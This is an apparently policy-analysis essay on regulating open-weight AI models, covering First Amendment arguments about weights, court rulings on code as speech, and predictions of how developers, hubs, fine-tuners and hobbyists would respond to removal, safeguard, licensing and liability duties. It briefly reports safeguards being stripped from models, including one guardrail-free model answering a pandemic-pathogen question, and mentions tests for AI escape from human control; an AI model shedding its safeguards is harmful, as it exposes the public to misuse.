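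Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view of language models. Their developers choose which texts to train on, much as an editor chooses what to print, and the weights represent the result. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. Like weights, a digital photograph is unreadable without software, yet it can still be speech. Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can be expressive. Under this approach, a law aimed at language models would face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

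The comparison to a photograph is helpful but limited, because decoding a photograph returns the picture the photographer took, while running a model can produce endless text its developer never saw. Paradis concedes that models are more abstract than ordinary compression but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive. Rozenshtein's point about unreadable numbers is also limited, because researchers are slowly learning to interpret weights, and some publish models so that colleagues can study them.

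The most relevant recent ruling is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), which concerns digital files for printing guns. New Jersey made it a crime to give these files to unlicensed residents, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes them, sued. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, upheld the dismissal of the case. The judges held that code can be speech, but that free-speech protection does not cover "purely functional code". Anyone claiming protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas, and Defense Distributed had not explained what its files communicated.

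Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as partly good news for technology companies because it confirmed that code can qualify as speech. But the judges also rejected the broad reasoning in *Junger*, which had compared source code to a musical score. They wrote that code can make a machine do something, while a score has no purely functional use.

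Courts in the Third Circuit must now consider the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. Under this test, identical weights could be speech in one case and not in another. A researcher who publishes a model for colleagues to examine would have a fairly good claim that the weights are speech. Someone who uploads an "uncensored" copy for strangers to run would have a weaker claim, unless the upload was itself a protest, an exception Rozenshtein also recognises.

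Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the Third Circuit's approach conflicts with *Junger*, under which a court would first treat the files as speech and consider their function later. The petition calls the files "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves. Weights also do nothing until another program loads them, so a victory for Defense Distributed could help people who publish models. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can request a response, so this does not mean that the Court will take the case.

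Users may have rights of their own. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing and using open models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's outputs are speech and dismisses the idea that "words strung together" might not be. Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a chatbot's answer expresses neither the user's ideas nor the developer's, but he accepts that tools for speaking get some weaker protection. Rozenshtein doubts that users' rights would extend to weights, because most people use AI through a company's servers. His argument is less convincing now that open models are more popular, and a person who wants to use AI privately may have good reason to avoid those servers.

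Even speech can be regulated, as the DeCSS ruling showed. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a blog post sympathetic to much broader protection for speech, makes the same point about renewed claims that models are speech. Courts applied intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test, to DeCSS. Under this test, the government needs an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict speech much more than that aim requires. Preventing mass casualties would easily qualify as an important aim. A law that covered thousands of harmless models might still restrict too much, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) warned in comments to the US government that rules for open models may need tailoring for this reason.

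Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. A new system could easily include the firm deadlines and court review that the encryption rules lacked. A law that told developers which documents to leave out of their training data would interfere directly with the choices that Paradis considers protected, much more than a law that required them to test the finished model. This difference is awkward for regulators, because filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that fine-tuners find hard to undo.

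## What the record predicts for particular duties

In the software cases, volunteers usually complied with duties that took little more than an email, and worked around duties that would have ended a project or cut off its users. The same is probably true of open-weight models, but the people involved differ much more in how much money they have and how easy they are to find. The table shows each group's most likely response, assuming a realistic chance that the penalty is enforced.

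| Duty | Original developer | Large hub | Commercial fine-tuner | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify an authority of a release | Complies | Automates the notice | Complies | Complies if the hub sends the notice |
| Document a modified model | Complies | Makes the fields compulsory | Uses a template | Writes the minimum |
| Remove a model on notice | Deletes its own listing | Removes what people report | Switches models | Usually does nothing; a few re-upload |
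| Keep safeguards when fine-tuning | Adds a licence term | Removes obvious cases | Tries to comply, with lapses | Seldom thinks about it; some refuse |
| Check identity or age before download | Leaves it to the hub | Builds a check or blocks the country | Passes the check once | Passes it or finds another copy |
| Obtain a licence before release | Applies, waits or keeps the weights closed | Removes unlicensed models | Uses a licensed model | Keeps using existing copies |

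### Notifying an authority

Debian automated its encryption notices in 2002 and sent them for years. China now imposes a similar duty on AI exporters. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce, has required exporters since 16 October to register certain technologies, including 23 in AI, before transferring them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the thresholds for large models as training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. Technology that is already public is exempt.

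Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could now release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote. If the report is right, it fits Debian's experience well, and other large developers would very probably register too. The form suits a sale better than a public release because exporters must say who will receive the technology and in which country.

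Commercial fine-tuners would probably send notices too. The prediction for hobbyists is less certain. Debian's volunteers complied because the project's upload system wrote the notices for them, and a hub could do the same whenever someone uploads a model. Without that, most hobbyists would probably never hear of the duty. Large numbers of unprompted notices from individual uploaders would refute this prediction about hobbyists. The prediction for companies would be refuted if a major developer stopped publishing to avoid registering.

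### Documenting a modified model

A duty to document changes would lead to a lot of documentation, much of it useless. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. A hub could raise both figures to nearly 100% by making the fields compulsory. A large hub would probably do this, because it would take little effort and would put the blame for wrong answers on the uploader.

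Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card stating which models a new model descends from, where its safety training came from and how it performs in safety tests. Training software could fill in the ancestry automatically, since it loads the starting model's file. But somebody has to run the tests, and a hobbyist who has spent $60 on a fine-tune is unlikely to give up another evening to do so.

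The closest software case is the birth-date field in systemd, which accepts 1 January 1900. A compulsory safety field on model cards would presumably accept "no known issues". It is fairly safe to predict that most hobbyists would write something like that, given how they treat the existing fields. Original developers and commercial fine-tuners would write something more careful, because customers and regulators might read it. A regulator could check the prediction about hobbyists by drawing a random sample of model cards a year after the duty began. The prediction would be wrong if most hobbyists' cards described a test that someone else could repeat.

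### Removing models on notice

Large hubs would mostly obey removal notices. GitHub took down youtube-dl and thousands of copies of Yuzu, and Hugging Face removed some of the models that journalists reported. The threat of a fine would make hubs remove models faster but probably less carefully, since a hub loses almost nothing by removing one model out of three million.

Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied moderation at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, explain why these decisions are difficult. A model can in a sense contain illegal content, but it is also an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but a model's file reveals little about how people will use it. In July 2026, the European Commission said it was examining reports of sexual abuse material made with tools on Hugging Face (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual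 abuse content*). If the Commission opens a case, the case may show how a large hub behaves when a fine is likely.

Under a removal order, the original developer would delete its own listing, and a commercial fine-tuner would switch to a permitted model. Most hobbyists would do nothing, but a few would re-upload the file. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful uses, describes a large-scale move to the archive CivArchive after Civitai changed its policy. It also reports that models remained available elsewhere after their original hubs removed them. DeCSS and Yuzu survived removal too, so some copies of any popular model very likely would as well. If a popular model were gone from every public site six months after a removal order, that would be good evidence against this prediction.

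### How much a removal duty reduces use

The survival of copies doesn't settle how many people stop using a model. A simple formula separates the factors:

fall in use = r × c × (1 − d)

Here r is the share of downloads that go through hubs the law can reach, c is the share of targeted models that those hubs remove, and d is displacement, the share of blocked use that moves to another source.

Suppose people download one kind of undressing model a million times a month. If r is 0.9, 900,000 of those downloads go through hubs within reach. If c is 0.8 and the removed models are about as popular as the rest, removal blocks 720,000 of them. If d is 0.5, half of the blocked downloads happen elsewhere and the other 360,000 don't happen, so total downloads fall by 36%. If d is 0.9, removal prevents 72,000 downloads, and the total falls by about 7%.

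All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured r across hubs, or d for any model removal. About one in ten of the models that Civitai deleted reappeared on Hugging Face within two months, but that is a share of files, not downloads.

| Displacement (d) | Fall in use if r = 0.9 and c = 0.8 | Fall in use if hubs remove everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 50% |
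| 0.9 | 7% | 10% |

Displacement matters most because the other two factors have little room to improve. Going from 80% removal on most hubs to complete removal on all of them multiplies the effect by only 1.4, while reducing displacement from 0.9 to 0.5 multiplies it by five. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore probably spend less on finding the last few listings and more on the indexes and archives that lead people to copies.

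Displacement also depends on what hubs remove. If they remove one general image model and leave fifty similar ones, users will take another, and d will be close to 1. A model fine-tuned to depict a particular actress has few substitutes, so its users have to find a copy or give up. Displacement may also change over time, starting low in the first week and rising as archivists get organised.

The factors also affect each other, since people have fewer places to go when more hubs remove a model, so d falls as r rises. *Monet* recommends that hubs share hashes of the models they remove. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so it stays the same when someone renames the file. Shared hashes could have caught many of the Civitai models that people re-uploaded as "Test model". They would not catch a copy that someone had quantized or trained a little further, because any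 change to the weights produces a different hash.

In practice, c should be weighted by popularity. If 50 of 1,000 targeted models account for 90% of downloads, a hub that removed only those 50 would have an unweighted c of 0.05 but would block 90% of downloads. The figures also don't count people who keep using models they have already downloaded.

For rare, severe misuse, an average fall in downloads can be badly misleading. The formula counts a bored teenager and a would-be poisoner equally, and the 64% who remain after a 36% fall may include nearly everyone with a serious plan. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post, predicts that governments will step in if criminals use open models for widespread hacking, because the damage would be obvious long before it became catastrophic. Its author worries more about bioterrorism, although most bioterrorists have been "very bad at their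 job". The formula can't show whether removal would stop the incompetent ones.

### Keeping safeguards

A duty to keep a model's safeguards would be the hardest of the six to enforce against hobbyists. MacCarthy reports in Tech Policy Press that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy argues that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave them out. That is a fair argument for requiring developers to install safeguards, but the requirement wouldn't help much with people who deliberately remove them.

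The nearest software case is systemd, though it doesn't match this duty closely. The main distributions kept the official version, and a few people maintained copies without the birth-date field. Most hobbyists would probably leave the safeguards alone because they are working on something else. Those who make "uncensored" models would carry on, perhaps under pseudonyms. Commercial fine-tuners would want to comply, but fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, so they would need to test each model before and after training. Original developers might add a licence term but seldom enforce it.

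Hubs would act mainly on names and tags, because testing every model is expensive. They would flag some innocent models and miss some abusive ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms that people associate with abusive images. Those terms included "girl" and "realistic", which also appear on innocent models, and a careful uploader can avoid all of them.

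Stripped models will very likely stay available, but there is little evidence about how ordinary fine-tuners would respond. Researchers could test random samples of one popular model's fine-tunes from before and after such a law. If the share that still refused dangerous requests rose sharply, fine-tuners would have responded more than their treatment of licences suggests.

### Checking identity or age before download

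The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A hub that suddenly had to check identities would have much the same problem. It could block the state or country that imposed the requirement, as Civitai did in Britain and Bluesky did in Mississippi.

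With a year's notice, Hugging Face would more likely build the check for a market as large as the European Union, especially if Nvidia were paying. A smaller hub might still leave that market. Original developers would mostly rely on the hub, and a commercial fine-tuner would verify its account once. Many hobbyists would do the same, though some would object to handing over documents and look for a copy that doesn't require them.

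One verified user could supply that copy. Just Security objects that identity checks for export purposes would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. An American with a valid passport would pass such a check. Age checks are a little more promising because they are meant only to stop most children, whereas a determined adult can defeat an export control.

Hubs will probably either build the check or block the country, depending on the market and the deadline. The prediction about copies would be wrong if a country introduced checks, downloads there fell, and neither VPN use nor traffic to unofficial copies rose to replace them.

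### Obtaining a licence before release

Original developers would take a licensing duty seriously. In the 1990s, volunteers avoided one by having foreigners write the encryption code, but a company that needs millions of chip-hours can't move its work abroad so easily. Developers inside the licensing country would probably apply and wait, or keep the weights closed. Foreign developers might withhold their models from that country, much as Meta and Tencent excluded the European Union from some of their licences.

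China may provide the first real test. Once its revised export list takes effect, exporters of restricted technology will need licences, but open-source AI releases are to get them automatically. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that companies would basically be able to export as soon as they filed a declaration. For most developers, this would feel like a requirement to notify the government.

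However, officials could become stricter. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data". According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese authorities had already discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have published final rules.

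Hubs would remove unlicensed models in the countries concerned, and commercial fine-tuners would build on licensed ones. Hobbyists would keep using whatever was already public. Foreign models would fill some of the gap. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic, so customers who had lost access could switch almost immediately.

We can hold the prediction for developers with moderate confidence, because few companies in the software record had this much to lose. If a leading developer moved its staff and training abroad to publish anyway after being refused a licence, relocation would have worked much better than expected.

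### Export controls at chokepoints

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Dario Amodei's July statement for Anthropic singles out chips and the machines that make them. China can't yet produce enough of its own, so tighter controls would slow the training of models beyond the reach of US law. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. Chip controls are also limited because they mostly affect future training runs, not fine-tuning or weights that are already public.

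Governments can also control a model directly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the order to Anthropic relied partly on a rule that lets the Commerce Department tell a specific company that it needs a licence. Officials can therefore act by letter, without first writing a general rule. US controls have not so far covered published weights, so a letter to an open-weight developer would have to arrive before release.

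Adding Chinese developers to the Entity List is a much less natural fit. A source told Axios that listing them would effectively cut off American access to their models (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). But Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it "puzzling" to use export controls on what American companies take in. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. The government was relying more on procurement bans and on support for American competitors.

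### Banning models that fail a safety test

MacCarthy argues that mandatory safety reviews must be backed by a ban, or developers could ignore a bad result. Just Security proposes a similar system, in which every sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from, would have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. A model that failed a later test could be removed from that market. China already requires developers to pass content checks before they offer a model to the public there, so Chinese companies are familiar with this kind of system.

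A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy do the testing and would fine companies daily for violations, according to Biometric Update. Amodei went further in June by proposing that the government be able to block or reverse a release, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*.

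Reversal would come too late for published weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), raises the same difficulty because it would require companies to build a way to shut down their most powerful systems. Under a strict reading, the bill could stop a company from publishing such a model at all, but under a loose reading it would cover only the company's own servers.

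Amodei himself makes the best objection to banning use by American companies: people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He also concedes that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. Microsoft's open letter adds that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls a blanket ban on Chinese open models "imprudent and short-sighted", but accepts that particular models may deserve scrutiny.

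The software record mostly supports Amodei's objection. A ban would quickly remove a failed model from American products, since companies have lawyers and can switch to other models, but hobbyists and criminals could keep using it. A test before publication avoids this problem for any developer required to take it. The NTIA, a US agency that reviewed open-weight models, more cautiously recommended that the government collect evidence and change its policy only when the risks crossed specified thresholds. That is reasonable for harms that build up gradually, but it works less well for a model that crosses the threshold on the day of its release.

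### Liability for hubs and cloud companies

In 2025, the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The order was meant to make companies careful by putting the cost of breaches on those that could pay. But nobody can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so hubs would probably remove Chinese models, much as small projects blocked Brazil when they thought they couldn't meet its age rules. Start-ups that rely on those models would lose access to them, though anyone who already had copies would keep them.

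The case for hub liability is stronger where the law now targets apps. The Next Web points out that if a government bans one undressing app, the underlying model stays on a hub, where the next app can use it. A duty on the hub would at least cover the model that the apps share. The objection is that a hub unsure which general image models are too easy to misuse would tend to remove anything doubtful.

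The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts open-source software outside commercial activity but covers open weights in a commercial product. Gomes expects it to make cloud providers, hosts and fine-tuning services liable for foreseeable harm when safeguards are missing or defective. That liability would give commercial fine-tuners a good reason to test their models. It would hardly affect hobbyists, and its effect on a hub that only stores free files is doubtful.

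Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would make developers of frontier models strictly liable, so an injured person would not have to prove the developer was careless. It would also void contracts that make others cover the developer's losses, so a developer couldn't use its licence to pass those losses on to fine-tuners. Developers of closed models could respond by monitoring their users, but developers of open models would probably stop publishing their most capable weights, which some supporters of the bill may regard as a success.

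According to Truth on the Market, the firms that provide access to models are often the best positioned to deal with misuse. That is plausible for a cloud company that runs a model for its customers, but one that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has loaded. The Biden administration proposed reporting duties for cloud companies, but they never took effect. Large providers would probably comply with such duties, and some customers would probably move to foreign providers or to their own hardware.
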